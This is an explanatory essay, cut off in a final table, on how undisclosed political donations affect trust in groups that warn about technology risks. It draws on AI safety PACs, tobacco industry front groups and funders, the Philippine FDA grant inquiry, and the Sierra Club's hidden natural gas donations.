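# Undisclosed political spending and public trust in groups that warn about technology risks

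## How political donors stay hidden, and whose trust is at stake

Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. It is usually legal in the United States, where companies, unions and individuals may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. Some of the organisations they spend through need not name their donors. Vandewalker (2026), in *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure*, put dark money in the 2024 elections at $1.9 billion, nearly twice the previous record, set in 2020.

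Some of the people who warn against industries spend money on politics without disclosing it, as industries themselves do. Risk advocates are people and groups that campaign for limits on a product or technology because of the harm it may do. Most people cannot check for themselves whether a chemical is toxic or an AI system dangerous, so risk advocates rely on credibility, which is how far an audience believes a speaker to be honest and competent on the subject. Secret funding may damage that credibility, but whether it does, and with which audience, is much less obvious than critics of dark money tend to assume.

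Public First Action, a US group that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue on its website. In April 2026, the AI policy news site Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to election committees without naming the donors. The only publicly known donor was the AI company Anthropic, which had barred the group from using its $20 million to influence federal elections, so Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from others. The group declined to discuss its donors, and federal election law does not require it to, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted. Public First Action's main opponent, Leading the Future, is a committee funded by AI investors and executives. It names all its direct donors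 but also finances a nonprofit that does not name its own.

Transformer granted that the two kinds of openness serve different purposes. Information about AI models lets the public judge a technology, while donor lists help prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to influence them. A critic can still ask why a group that demands openness about AI models keeps its donor list private.

### The legal vehicles

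US charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations after a section of the tax code, may not campaign in elections and may lobby only a little, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4) group, or "social welfare" nonprofit, may campaign for or against candidates as long as this is not its primary activity, although the IRS, the US tax authority, may tax its political spending. Neither kind generally has to make its donors public. The public copy of a nonprofit's annual return omits contributors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

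A super PAC may accept gifts of any size and spend without limit on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must also report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and the FEC publishes the reports. *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), set out these duties in 2016, and they still applied when CRS updated *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* in 2025.

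Limited liability companies (LLCs) are ordinary businesses, but a donor can also use one to hide their identity. Brown (2022), a lawyer writing for the firm Holland & Knight, described how campaign reports often listed only the company, not its owners. The rules have since tightened. According to the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025), a gift from a company with a single owner counts as the owner's gift, unless the company has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. A company taxed that way may give to a super PAC in its own name. Four FEC commissioners stated in September 2024 that using such a company to hide the true donor is illegal, but enforcement depends on someone discovering it.

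A pass-through is an organisation or company that receives money and gives it to others, so that the records show its name instead of the donor's. Both 501(c)(4) groups and LLCs can act as pass-throughs.

### One million dollars, followed to the screen

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to Example Action, an invented 501(c)(4) group, and attaches no instructions. Example Action spends $600,000 on research, public education and lobbying. It gives the other $400,000 to Example PAC, a super PAC, which buys a television ad urging people to vote against a candidate for Congress.

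This arrangement stays within the rules for two reasons. Campaigning takes up less than half of the money, so on the usual reading it is not the group's primary activity. The donor also did not give for the purpose of paying for election advertisements, and the Congressional Research Service identified that purpose as the deciding test for whether a donor's name must be reported to the FEC. A donor who wants to stay unnamed therefore makes an unrestricted gift and lets the group decide how to spend it.

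Television viewers see a disclaimer identifying who paid for the advertisement. The FEC's *Nonconnected committee independent expenditure TV ad disclaimer example* requires the payer's full name; an address, telephone number or website; and a statement that no candidate authorised the message. A representative also speaks a line taking responsibility, and the written version has to fill at least four percent of the picture's height for four seconds. The disclaimer names Example PAC, but not Example Action or the donor.

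The election filings contain more detail. Example PAC must report a purchase of this size within 48 hours, or within 24 hours just before an election. That report names the candidate and states whether the advertisement supports or opposes them, but it doesn't list donors. The committee lists those later in its regular monthly or quarterly report, where the entry reads "Example Action, $400,000". Real filings are similar. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described a super PAC that received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in one reporting period. Allies of the main parties use the same route on a larger scale. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* counted $197.7 million that four super PACs, two allied with each party, received from affiliated dark money groups between January 2025 and June 2026.

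Only Example Action knows who gave the million. Under May 2020 regulations, a 501(c)(4) group must tell the IRS the size of each large gift but not who gave it, though it must keep donors' names and produce them if the IRS examines it (Inside Political Law, *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits*, 2020). If the donor had written the $400,000 cheque directly to Example PAC, the FEC's website would list their name and employer.

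### Unnamed donors, late names and hidden purposes

No public record names Example Action's donor. Even when one does name a donor, the affected voters may not learn the name, because the filing comes after the vote or because hardly anyone reads it.

Before a Colorado primary at the end of June 2026, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The Fund then spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel and $1 million opposing his rival Shannon Bird, and did not have to report where the money came from until the following month. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* disclosed the transfer the day after Rutinel won. A spokesperson for Public First Action confirmed the gift and said that the Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told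 Transformer that the pattern resembled that of committees that form shortly before an election to exploit gaps in the reporting calendar. A group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had recently used a similar method in Illinois, sending $5.3 million through two committees with unrelated themes and disclosing it only after the primary.

The Colorado advertisements also hid their funder's purpose, which a prompt filing would not have revealed. The ones Transformer found on Meta and Google dealt with immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and did not mention AI policy, the funder's reason for existing. Public First Action has likewise accused Leading the Future of hiding its purpose by publicly asking for a single federal standard on AI while privately fighting regulation outright. There is a similar ambiguity about Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose large gifts to Leading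 the Future are publicly recorded. He gives in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

A law that forced 501(c)(4) groups to list their large donors would expose Example Action's benefactor, and with faster reporting, Colorado's voters would have known where the $2 million came from. Neither change would require political spenders to advertise on the issue they care about.

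### Who would lose trust, and how it would show

The advertisements are aimed at the general public. If hiding its donors makes the public trust an advocacy group less, polls should show the loss, for instance in the share of people who say they believe what the group tells them. But polls measure this poorly. Few respondents have heard of any particular advocacy group, and if the share stays steady, people may have forgiven the secrecy or never learned of it.

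Members, staff, donors and partner organisations know more, and their own reputations are tied to the group's. If they lost trust in it, they would resign, stop donating or withdraw endorsements. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to a committee in the Public First network, was the only donor whose reaction Transformer obtained. He said that routing money through a 501(c)(4) group "seems pretty standard". Partners can also keep their distance for reasons unrelated to trust. The Democrats' main super PAC for House races reportedly discouraged the leading AI groups from spending on Rutinel's contest, but that may be only because the seat was likely to be a battleground in November.

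Journalists and legislators read filings as part of their work. Their distrust would show in hostile coverage, awkward questions at hearings, and formal inquiries. In a mild example, the Transformer article of April 2026 said that Public First Action's main criticism of its opponent "loses a lot of its punch" while the group keeps its own funding opaque. This audience is small, but the other two audiences learn about hidden donors largely from it.

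### Why secrecy might cost trust

Researchers usually break credibility into parts, and *There is not one public* identifies three: competence, integrity and goodwill towards the audience. Keeping a donor's name secret does not affect whether an advocate understands toxicology or machine learning, so any damage should be to perceived integrity and goodwill. The damage is unlikely to be enormous. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which a more credible source shifted attitudes by a modest 0.35 to 0.42 of a standard deviation, measured straight after the message. The effect varied with what people already knew and how firmly they held their views.

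One reason to expect a loss of trust is that a hidden donor suggests a hidden interest. In the experiment behind *Beware of vested interests*, participants read a claim about chocolate milk and a table of figures that supposedly supported it. The claim came from an industry lobbyist, a speaker for a public health insurer, or a university scientist. Participants who interpreted the table correctly suspected an attempt to deceive only when the lobbyist argued in favour of chocolate milk, a claim that matched the lobbyist's interest. People who do not know who the donor is cannot check for such a match, and may assume the worst or assume nothing.

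A donor's interest is also harder to guess when the money goes to risk advocates, though it could well be commercial. Anthropic, which sells AI systems, announced in July 2026 that it had given Public First Action $40 million in total, none of it for elections, and argued for policies that require transparency from AI developers (Anthropic 2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the industry players spending to get the AI policies they prefer. Other donors may have more innocent reasons to avoid publicity. Vandewalker, who wants Congress to end dark money, acknowledges that some donors to a 2008 California ballot measure against same-sex marriage reported death threats after the state published their names.

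The other reason is hypocrisy. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who urges the audience to use less energy and recommends one of six climate policies. When asked about his own home, he describes either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large house with a high one. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher scored 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. Support for the recommended policy was also lower when he had the large house. One of the six questions behind the score was whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, so part of the gap was built into the measure. But that question could account for at most a third of a point, so some of the 0.44 gap must reflect doubts about his sincerity,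 authority or advice. The participants came from an online panel and leaned liberal, so the exact figures may not hold for the country as a whole.

A group that wants AI companies to publish safety information but withholds its donors' names contradicts itself less directly than the researcher with the high heating bill, who does what he tells others not to do. How much this difference helps the group depends on why people dislike hypocrites. Jillian Jordan and colleagues at Yale argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that hypocrites send a false signal, because condemning a fault implies that one does not share it. In their experiments, people who condemned a fault but admitted to committing it themselves were judged no worse than people who committed it and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites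 Because They Deceive Us*, Jordan called the extent of the forgiveness "striking". If the theory carries over from individuals to organisations, a group that openly says it protects its donors' names, and explains why, should suffer less than one whose secrecy a reporter uncovers. A second study by Attari and colleagues is compatible with this, as a researcher who cut his energy use regained much of his lost credibility.

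### Why it might not

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the damaging fact, so nobody had to find it in a quarterly report. A voter in Colorado could not have learned about the $2 million before polling day, and a viewer of Example PAC's advertisement sees four seconds of small print that identifies only the super PAC. Even people who notice a dubious source may not stay doubtful. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, found that subjects at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but over time stopped connecting it with its source and came to accept it. A campaign that reaches people weeks before they vote could benefit from this effect.

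People may also judge an advocate by party, or by whether they already agree with the message. In the study by Attari and colleagues, conservatives rated the climate researcher as less credible than liberals did, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for participants' beliefs about climate change. In the team's earlier experiments, though, a large carbon footprint damaged the researcher's credibility even among people who cared a great deal about the climate.

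In two experiments with environmental scientists as the speakers, *Values in environmental research* found that acknowledging one's values may reduce credibility with the public, with some evidence that the reaction depends on whether the listener shares those values. Naming a donor probably has a similar effect, reassuring people who like the donor and alarming those who do not. A risk advocacy group deciding whether to publish its donor list therefore has to weigh the suspicion that withholding it may cause against the reaction to the names on it.

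## Tobacco: industry front groups and the funders of tobacco control

Health researchers routinely ask who paid for a claim, in large part because of tobacco companies. For decades the companies financed research and campaigns that looked independent. When their internal papers became public in the 1990s, journals, universities and governments turned against their money. Later disputes were less clear-cut. Philip Morris International openly funded an anti-smoking foundation, and most health bodies still refused to deal with the foundation. In the Philippines, officials at a health regulator at first denied taking money from anti-tobacco donors, and hostile legislators used the denial against them.

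### Independent in appearance

In 1954 the chief executives of the biggest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Surgeons had published evidence connecting smoking with lung cancer as early as 1939. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives to support science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt. The committee's original name made its sponsors obvious, but the public could not see that its purpose was to reassure smokers and keep a scientific controversy alive.

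The smokers' rights groups of the 1990s also hid their sponsors. They were front groups, which present themselves as independent but are created or controlled by an interest they do not make clear. The National Smokers Alliance used direct marketing and street-level organising to recruit ordinary smokers, many of whom were presumably sincere. Executives of the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller were active in the group. SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*, an entry in a wiki critical of the industry, describes how the group kept its corporate funders' names off its materials so that the public would not see its members as pawns of Philip Morris.

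Lawsuits by US states and disclosures by whistleblowers then made the companies' internal papers public. Researchers published the first study of them in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A 1989 planning document for a major British company described voluntary agreements with governments as a way to fend off binding rules and gain credibility with officials. *‘Public enemy no. 1’* reports that by 2000, Philip Morris's own research placed it among the least trusted corporations in the United States. This is the clearest sign of lost trust in the tobacco record, but it cannot isolate the effect of secret sponsorship, because the internal papers also showed that the companies had known their products were addictive and caused cancer.

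### Rules against the money

Under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ended the states' lawsuits, the companies had to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, forbade them to rebuild these bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

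Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". By July 2012, 176 parties had ratified the treaty, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, though the United States had only signed it. Article 5.3 applies only to the tobacco industry, so it does not cover a charity that pays a government agency to regulate tobacco more strictly.

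In medicine, people with a conflict of interest usually declare it and let the audience judge. *Does the source of funding matter?* (van Zyl-Smit and Grigg, 2018) explains this practice and argues that tobacco money is harder to deal with. Many journals no longer consider a declaration enough. The American Thoracic Society has refused work funded by the tobacco industry since 1995, PLOS Medicine since 2010, and the BMJ and Tobacco Control since 2013, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*. In October 2004, two posters at a meeting of the International Society for the Prevention of Tobacco Induced Diseases acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. The society's executive committee expressed regret and endorsed a position statement, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004).

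A rule that excludes people who declare tobacco money gives them a reason not to declare it. *Standardised tobacco packaging*, a study of the British fight over plain cigarette packs, counted how often opponents with financial ties to tobacco companies disclosed those ties. Forty-three organisations that campaigned actively did so in 15 of 31 pieces of correspondence and 27 of 150 public communications. Tobacco companies, and recipients of their money who played a background role, were far more open, and 41 of their 42 research reports named the funder. But when the active campaigners cited company-funded research in press releases, they named the funder in only 6 of 20 cases.

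*New image, same tactics* reports that two Australian trade bodies, one for convenience stores and one for grocers, refused to tell a 2023 Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money they had received.

### A funder that gave its name

In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to create the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's stated goal was to end smoking, partly through "harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less dangerous sources of nicotine. Philip Morris was then expanding sales of heated tobacco products, which it marketed as less dangerous than cigarettes. The foundation named its funder from the start and published a list of its grantees. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* records that the foundation's tax returns showed all its money came from Philip Morris.

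Health bodies still rejected the foundation. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it, because they regarded its money as tobacco industry money (*Heated tobacco products*). The foundation's president, Derek Yach, later wrote an open letter inviting WHO's executive board to collaborate. *Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation, reports that 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged WHO to decline. *Public health round-up* reports that in early 2019 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the board that WHO would not partner with the foundation and advised governments to do the same.

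*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* strongly supports the refusals and attributes them entirely to the foundation's funding and its position as an industry proxy, not to its specific arguments. The treaty's supporters wanted refusals made on that basis, but harm reduction advocates complain about it because a sound argument would have been refused too.

The critics objected to the terms of the funding as well as its source. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* reports that the foundation's governing documents made Philip Morris's payments conditional on work towards stated goals that suited the company. Disclosing a donor's identity does not show that the recipient is free of the donor's control.

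Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, followed the foundation from 2017 to 2021 and found that it and its grantees often obscured its link to the tobacco industry, despite claims of transparency. In one case, a British doctor wrote in the journal BJGP Open that neither she nor the research centre she directed had taken tobacco industry money. The journal's *Correction* (2021) added that the centre had received grants from the foundation. Her statement was accurate only if those grants did not count as tobacco industry money, which was disputed.

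In September 2023 the foundation and Philip Morris ended the pledge early. The company paid a final $122.5 million, after paying $17.5 million in July. In May 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking and announced a grant to the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, to study nicotine dependence among people on low incomes (Global Action to End Smoking, 2024). The foundation's chief executive, Cliff Douglas, had earlier run tobacco control at the American Cancer Society. He said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024).

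Opponents did not accept this. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts* (2024) called the group's work "fully aligned" with Philip Morris's interests, and STOP, an industry watchdog, called it "business as usual" in its *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking’s Tax Returns* (2025). The group had put most of its remaining Philip Morris money into US corporate bonds and Treasury securities, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*, so it was still funded by the company's gift. No contract could answer an objection to where the money came from, but severing the pledge does weaken the separate objection that Philip Morris could stop paying if it disliked the work.

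### Bloomberg's grants

Many of the foundation's critics also depend on one donor. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, has been the tobacco control movement's most generous supporter. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *Vital Strategies* (2022), a post on a blog hostile to the movement, traces his money to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and to STOP, which funds Anna Gilmore's research group at the University of Bath. Gilmore co-wrote the 2023 study of the foundation. This funding doesn't make the findings wrong, and anyone can check the tax returns on which much of the criticism rests. But readers who discount a vaping group's research because of its funder should at least want to know who funds the group's critics.

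Most of Bloomberg's spending is public. He and Matthew Myers, the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, announced a $160 million campaign against youth vaping in a New York Times article in 2019. In San Francisco, he gave $9.4 million to committees defending the city's e-cigarette restrictions in two referendums, 84 percent of all they raised, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bloomberg’s Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping* (2021). One committee was called San Francisco Kids vs. Big Tobacco, a name that described the cause but not the donor. Tobacco companies, led by the e-cigarette maker Juul, spent far more and lost both votes. The results do not show whether voters knew about Bloomberg's funding or cared about it.

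Bloomberg's critics are more worried about his dominance than about secrecy. Ethan Nadelmann, the founder of the Drug Policy Alliance, told the Chronicle that there was essentially no philanthropic money left for harm reduction. The American Cancer Society, which receives Bloomberg grants, used to advise that switching completely to e-cigarettes was preferable to smoking and now says that people should not use them to quit. The society attributes the change to the growth of vaping and US regulators' failure to act. The timing fits either that explanation or the influence of the grants, because the US Surgeon General declared youth vaping an epidemic in 2018, a year before Bloomberg announced the campaign. Vaping360's *Bloomberg refuses proposed discussion of vaping* quotes a letter in which another group of critics asked how the foundation would correct a mistaken policy, since it answers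 to no one outside.

Myers replied that the harm to children far outweighed any documented benefit to adult smokers, and Kelly Henning, who leads Bloomberg's public health work, described the rise in youth use as "an alarm bell". Both defended the policy on its merits without addressing who holds a very large donor to account.

### The Philippine inquiry

The grant that caused the most political trouble was a small one, worth up to $150,430. The Philippine Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed the agreement in December 2016 with Vital Strategies, a New York health organisation that was distributing Bloomberg's money. The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union) later took over managing the grant. According to the Philippine House of Representatives' *Committee Report* (2021), the money was to strengthen the agency's regulation of tobacco between February 2017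 and June 2020, and most of it went on temporary staff. The agreement disclosed that the money came from Bloomberg Philanthropies.

At an online public consultation on heated tobacco rules on 8 October 2020, Estrellita Suansing, a member of Congress, asked whether the FDA had taken money from any international organisation. According to the lawmakers, whose account the Inquirer reported in *House suspends public consultations on vape, heated tobacco*, the officials said no until Suansing pointed to the Bloomberg grant. Suansing and Deogracias Savellano, who represented a tobacco-growing province, then called for an inquiry, and a House committee held hearings in March and June 2021.

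The lawmakers' main charge was that foreign money had bought Philippine regulation. Sharon Garin called the grant "tantamount to bribery", according to Tobacco Asia's *Philippines lawmakers push back against Bloomberg*. Vaping groups, including the Nicotine Consumers Union of the Philippines and the e-cigarette sellers' association, agreed and complained of a conflict of interest (Journal News, *FDA urged to reject foreign money influencing local policy*). CAPHRA, a regional harm reduction group, said it was "alarmed". The tobacco control advocate Ulysses Dorotheo pointed out to Villaruel (2021), in *Philippines*, that CAPHRA belonged to an international network that had a grant from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.

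Rolando Enrique Domingo, the FDA's director general, replied that the law expressly allowed the agency to accept grants. The money had gone into an official fund, government auditors had found nothing wrong, and the agency had returned what it did not spend. He added that The Union and Bloomberg, unlike tobacco companies, sold nothing that the FDA regulated. An assistant commissioner of the Civil Service Commission, which oversees officials' conduct, told the committee that the FDA had broken no law, and that it would have done so only if the donor had directly interfered in making policy.

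It is harder to tell whether the donors influenced the rules. Staff paid from the grant did the research behind the regulations, and an FDA director, Ana Rivera, said the agency had used terms and concepts from anti-tobacco groups' proposals where they matched WHO's position. But the agency rejected those groups' main demand, a total ban, and a law Congress passed in January 2020 already required it to regulate these products. Rivera told the hearing that the agreement gave the donors no say over policy. Rufus Rodriguez, one of the lawmakers, answered that nobody "would put that in fine print". The donors may not have needed a say, because Rivera said the agency's own advocacy was "really against tobacco", so they were paying for work it already wanted to do.

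The committee called the grant's propriety "questionable" and concluded that officials might be administratively liable, despite the Civil Service Commission's view. Its most damaging finding was that the FDA "failed to disclose said funding until questioned", which cast doubt on the agency's fairness. The committee said the FDA should at least have announced the grant when the consultation began. The agency would have lost little by doing so, since the grant was lawful and documented. Disclosure would not have satisfied another lawmaker, Rodante Marcoleta, who objected to any grant from an advocacy group but said that one from a neutral organisation might have been different.

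The committee was much more lenient about the tobacco industry's money. It urged a quick review of the Philippine rule that puts Article 5.3 into practice, and argued that the government should be able to accept tobacco companies' donations, with some restrictions on communication. According to Valderama (2022), in *Emasculating the FDA*, several lawmakers who questioned the FDA had gone on sponsored trips to tobacco facilities in Europe. Villaruel reported that a foundation distributing Philip Morris donations had sent pandemic aid to places and organisations with links to five of these lawmakers. Both articles disclose at the end that they had support from tobacco control groups.

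### What happened to trust

No study appears to have measured whether a funding dispute changed the public's trust in a tobacco control body. *Tobacco Harm Reduction as a Path to Restore Trust in Tobacco Control* (2021) argues that trust in public health has eroded and lists honesty among the five qualities that make people trust an institution, but it does not test how a donor affects that trust. The closest survey evidence is about how trust relates to smoking behavior. *The associations between the credibility of the tobacco control regulatory body* reports that Saudi smokers who thought their regulator competent and public-spirited were more confident and ready to change their smoking. But among those who had tried to quit, people who believed the regulator acted in the public interest were less likely to have used nicotine replacement. These are correlations, so they do not show that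 losing credibility would make people smoke more.

In the Philippines, legislators' behaviour is a poor measure of lost trust, though it is easier to observe. On 25 May 2021, the House passed a bill to move control of vaping products from the FDA to the trade department and lower the minimum age for buying them from 21 to 18. The inquiry still had one hearing left and did not report until August. Savellano told the committee that protecting tobacco farmers was his mandate. Lawmakers like him had reasons to oppose the FDA regardless of who paid its staff, and the undisclosed grant gave them a respectable argument for doing so.

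Health groups, by contrast, kept supporting the FDA. Dorotheo, who heads a Southeast Asian tobacco control alliance, called the hearings a "smokescreen" for taking away the agency's powers. Domingo left his post in January 2022. Three weeks later, he told Valderama that the fight against tobacco was "really tiring" and that it was hard to find allies outside the health agencies.

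## Environmental and food campaigns with undisclosed donors

The Philippine lawmakers who attacked the FDA over its donor had their own reasons to oppose it, but the Sierra Club, the oldest and largest grassroots environmental organisation in the United States, had to answer to its own members. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's biggest natural gas companies, while several of the Club's local chapters were fighting gas drilling. As a 501(c)(4) group, the Club did not have to name its donors. No campaign finance report would have listed them either, because the Club used the money to oppose coal plants, not in elections.

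### Gas money against coal

Burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning coal, and in the 2000s many environmental groups accepted it as a "bridge fuel" until wind and solar power could take over. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign, which began in 2002, tried to stop utilities from building coal-fired plants. The Club's board concluded that gas might have to fill some of the gap, according to the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, a statement by Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010. Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake, which sold gas, gave most of the money. He said later that he did not regret working with the Club, because customers who gave up coal would turn to gas.

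Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, promoted gas in public. Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*, which broke the story in February 2012, reported that Pope joined McClendon on promotional trips in 2009 while McClendon's money was reaching the Club anonymously. Brune told Time that the gifts came with no strings attached and had not pushed the Club to favour gas. That is plausible, since other environmentalists, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were recommending gas in similar terms. But Pope had been less reassuring about large gifts in general. A few months before the disclosure, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group’s direction* that a fall in individual donations had made the Club "more reliant on money that came with strings". He and the board had thought the extra influence worth some loss of flexibility.

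Members who lived near the wells saw gas differently. Companies were extracting it by fracking, or pumping millions of gallons of water and chemicals into rock, and people in New York, Pennsylvania and West Virginia feared for their water. The Club's Atlantic Chapter, which covers New York State, called for a ban in October 2009. Burger, a co-chair of the chapter's gas drilling task force, recalls in *Fracking* that the national organisation told the chapter its resolution conflicted with Club policy and asked it not to mention the resolution in public. The chapter's vice chair said the national Club went further and told it to retract the resolution, according to Dirt's *Local Sierra Club chapter says it received gag order over fracking* (2012). In West Virginia, Beth Little, a chapter board member, complained in *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma* that the national position "makes us look like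 the extremists".

In November 2009 the New York chapter sent delegates to the Club's headquarters in San Francisco. Burger writes that most of the national directors they met knew very little about fracking, and that the few who knew more insisted that gas was a bridge fuel. The delegates suspected something was wrong. Nobody has established how many of the directors knew about Chesapeake's money then. Pope did not answer Time's questions, and the Club had not told its ordinary members about the money.

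### Ending the gifts and keeping the secret

Brune came from the Rainforest Action Network, a smaller group known for confronting companies, and took over in March 2010. Within two days he called a meeting with delegates from New York and Pennsylvania to hear their complaints. He also learned of the gifts, and in August he recommended that the board end them. His memo, which Time quoted, argued that the gifts' secrecy and size had kept the Club from having "an open and candid relationship with our supporters". The board agreed and turned down a further $30 million. Brune said Chesapeake had promised this money verbally, and he put it at a quarter of the Club's annual budget. Chesapeake told Time that the two sides had ended the funding by mutual agreement.

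The Club gave up the money before it changed its mind about gas. In a September 2010 memo, the board's chairman, Robin Mann, still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". According to Mann, the Club had to refuse the money so that it could press for strict regulation without anyone questioning its independence.

After Brune named secrecy as part of the problem in his memo, the Club kept the secret for almost another 18 months. In that time he twice gave members answers that were literally true but omitted the past funding. The first was in May 2011, when Lisa Wright, who had served on the executive committee of a chapter in upstate New York, resigned her membership because the Club refused to oppose fracking outright. In her email, she complained of the Club's "corporate associations". Brune replied that the Club did not receive any money from McClendon, Chesapeake or the gas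 industry, and said he hoped this would ease her concerns. CounterPunch (2012) published the exchange after the story broke. Wright said she had understood the reply to mean that Brune had never taken such money, and called it misleading.

The second came just before the secret came out. Russell Mokhiber, who edits the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, gives his account of that week in *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012). He received a tip and called the Club on Monday. He also contacted Little and another West Virginia activist, Jim Sconyers, who emailed Brune to ask whether the Club had taken Chesapeake's money. Brune answered, "We do not and will not take any money from Chesapeake." A spokesperson sent Mokhiber nearly the same sentence on Tuesday. Mokhiber pointed out that he had asked about the past and heard nothing more until Thursday evening,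 when the spokesperson offered an interview with Brune and recommended a new article in Time.

Mokhiber concluded that the Club had not wanted his newsletter to break the story. Brune told Time that he was speaking up because President Obama had just praised gas drilling in the State of the Union address. Both explanations could be true, but the denials make it hard to credit the Club with volunteering the information. Brune argued that his answer had not been misleading because it did not address the past. As in the Philippine FDA case, the denial became an offence separate from the gift.

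### How members reacted

The Club held a conference call for members two days after the story appeared. Politico reported that many long-time supporters felt "angry, betrayed or misled", according to Global Energy Monitor's online reference entry *Sierra Club*. Kate Bartholomew, an elected member of the New York chapter's executive committee, asked how anyone could hide $25 million and said the secrecy betrayed the grassroots volunteers. An earlier Politico article, reproduced on the blog Eye on Miami (2012), quoted a former Florida member, December McSherry, who thought members should have debated the gifts before the Club took them. She had made the same complaint in 2008, when the Club licensed its name to the bleach maker Clorox for a line of cleaning products.

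Others were forgiving. Sconyers, who had received Brune's evasive email days earlier, called the gifts "unfortunate" and said he was willing to move past them. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben welcomed "the new transparency", and Josh Fox, who had directed the anti-fracking film *Gasland*, took the disclosure as a sign that the Club had turned against gas. Burger reported that many New York activists felt relieved because they had guessed the truth, but added that the national organisation still had "a long way to go to restore trust".

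This fits Jillian Jordan's account of hypocrisy, in which people forgive those who admit a fault much more readily than those they catch. Brune admitted the gifts only when a reporter was close to uncovering them, and some members thought he had confessed while others thought he had been caught. McKibben and Fox wanted an ally against fracking, and the policy change had just given them one, so their praise may have had little to do with openness. John Detwiler, a Pennsylvania activist, thought the gifts had become a scandal largely because public opinion about fracking had changed. He still wanted every environmental group that had taken gas money to disclose it, as a matter of "good organizational hygiene". Drajem (2012), in *Sierra Club Spurns $30 Million Gift as Fracking Turns Toxic*, reported that the American Lung Association had also accepted Chesapeake donations and was now urging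 stricter limits on gas drillers' methane emissions.

Reporters called people who were already active on gas. Membership rolls and accounts would better show ordinary members' views, but these records are patchy. Paid membership had fallen from 714,000 in 2005 to 616,000 in November 2011, before the disclosure, and the Los Angeles Times linked that period to discontent with Pope and large donors. Afterwards the Sierra Club mostly published a broader count. It claimed 1.4 million "members and supporters" in an undated fact sheet from around 2011, and more than two million on its website by November 2014. Supporters need not pay anything, so this apparent growth could conceal a continuing fall in paying members.

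The Sierra Club's accounts show no obvious loss. The table combines tax data from ProPublica's *Sierra Club* and Siviq's *Sierra Club* with a 2011 income figure from *Sierra Club*, a critical profile by the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | not available | $87.3 million | $50.3 million |
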